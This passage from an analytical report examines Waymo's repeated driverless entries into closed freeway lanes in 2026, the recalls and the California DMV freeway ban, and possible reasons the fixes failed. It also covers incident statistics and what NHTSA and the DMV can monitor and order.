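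Press accounts disagree about when this happened. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November and the traffic break to the following day. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places both in the previous week, and Barmann places the traffic break early in that week. Rivers, like Potter, puts the construction-zone entries one day before the traffic break. The Burlingame entries therefore most likely happened on 9 November, which matches the three entries in the recall filing, and the traffic break on 10 November. The DMV would then have acted a day later.

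There may still have been two groups of three cars, with the earlier one among the eight incidents up to 6 November. The date matters because entries on 5 November, before the software update, would show only that Waymo still had a problem to fix, while entries on 9 November came after its latest attempt to fix it. Whichever date is right for Burlingame, the filing lists three entries after the update, but the press accounts do not establish whether those three cars had already received the update.

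In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. It responded to eight entries in October and early November with a software update, but its cars were still using Bay Area freeways on 9 November. If the eight entries were spread over several weeks and cities, they may have looked like separate cases. According to Potter, a Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept when there were 11 entries in 40 days, after a recall for much the same behaviour.

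Waymo paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause also ended Waymo's trips from San Francisco to the airport. As of 30 November, the company had no final remedy and no permission to return to California's freeways.

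Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). KQED describes the ban as covering testing too, but the DMV's stated finding concerns driverless operations, so the ban apparently still allows tests with a person at the wheel.

### Why the first remedy did not hold

Waymo may have fitted its fixes too closely to the cases it had already seen. The spring events give this some support, since the company worked on closed ramps and planned closures in April, and in May its cars failed in another way, by driving between cones. Waymo named recognition as a possible cause in the June recall, and the November recall filing, as quoted by Wilkins, still describes "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the June update probably did not fully solve the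 problem.

A fix of this kind may miss related cases such as the traffic break. Two police cars weaving across a freeway serve the same purpose as a row of cones but look nothing like one, so a network that has learned more about cones would not necessarily handle the police cars any better.

Another possible explanation is distribution shift, meaning that the autumn closures used cone layouts Waymo had not trained or tested on. But the published accounts of the filing describe the lanes entered on 9 November only as marked with cones, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the layouts were unusual.

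Wider service could also have produced more failures even if the remedy worked fairly well. Waymo's cars made 13 wrong entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Their rate of wrong entries per mile fell by about three quarters if they drove three times as many freeway miles in the second period, but rose by about 70 percent if they drove half as many. Waymo has not published the mileage or the number of closures its cars passed correctly.

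The timing suggests the remedy may have helped at first. The spring entries fall on three dates. At that pace, about five more would have fallen in the nine weeks between the return of public rides and the start of October, yet press accounts of the filing mention none. But Waymo brought the rides back gradually, and it may have started its list on 1 October.

The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. A trained network may perform differently with new sensors, but new hardware can explain at most some of the autumn incidents, since Wilkins reports that they involved both generations.

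A later update could also have undone the June remedy, much as an update in 2025 introduced the school-bus fault. No public evidence supports this, but Waymo could check by running the June software on sensor recordings from the October failures. If the June software also failed to recognise those closures, the remedy never covered them. If it recognised them, a later change probably caused the problem. Log replay is enough for this test because recognising a closure doesn't depend on how other drivers respond.

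The absence of collisions is only partly reassuring. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as about 12 percent per entry. That limit is too low, because cars that entered the same closure on the same night faced similar conditions and weren't independent trials. The cars were also driving at speed through construction zones, where there are people on foot.

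### What regulators can see and order

NHTSA relies heavily on what companies report. The 2025 version of its standing order requires companies to report crashes, and none of the 24 wrong entries was a crash. NHTSA could have learned of them from complaints or news reports, but the detailed account came from Waymo's recall filings.

Federal rules require a manufacturer to file a report within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. Waymo met this deadline in June even though it made its decision 58 days after the first Phoenix entry, because the deadline runs from the company's decision rather than the first sign of trouble. NHTSA can investigate before a manufacturer decides, demand records and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to act. Waymo described both of its November recalls as voluntary.

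After a recall, NHTSA mainly checks that the company carries it out. Its June letter requires Waymo to file eight quarterly reports, then three annual ones. Such reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy. In the first construction-zone recall, all of them had received it by 29 June. A software recall can therefore be recorded as complete while the cars still do what it was meant to prevent. If a company has only a temporary fix, NHTSA can require an amended report describing the final remedy, as it did for the flood recall. It can also open a recall query to find out whether a remedy works. Claims Journal reports that it did so in November over the school-bus fix.

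California has more direct control because a driverless service there needs permits. The DMV approves the operational design domain, and the state's utilities commission separately oversees passenger service. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to exclude freeways. It could do this without waiting for a collision or for Waymo to acknowledge a defect. From July 2026, AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, also lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so violations can be recorded without a crash.

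The permit also changes who decides that a fix is good enough. After the June recall, Waymo chose when to send its cars back to the freeways. Now, at least in California, it has to convince the DMV first. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the pause was Waymo's own decision.

The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter, who reports no deadline or numerical target. If the target were to enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a wrong entry to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars met it. Those closures would also have to resemble the ones its cars will meet next, including closures made by two patrol cars and no cones.
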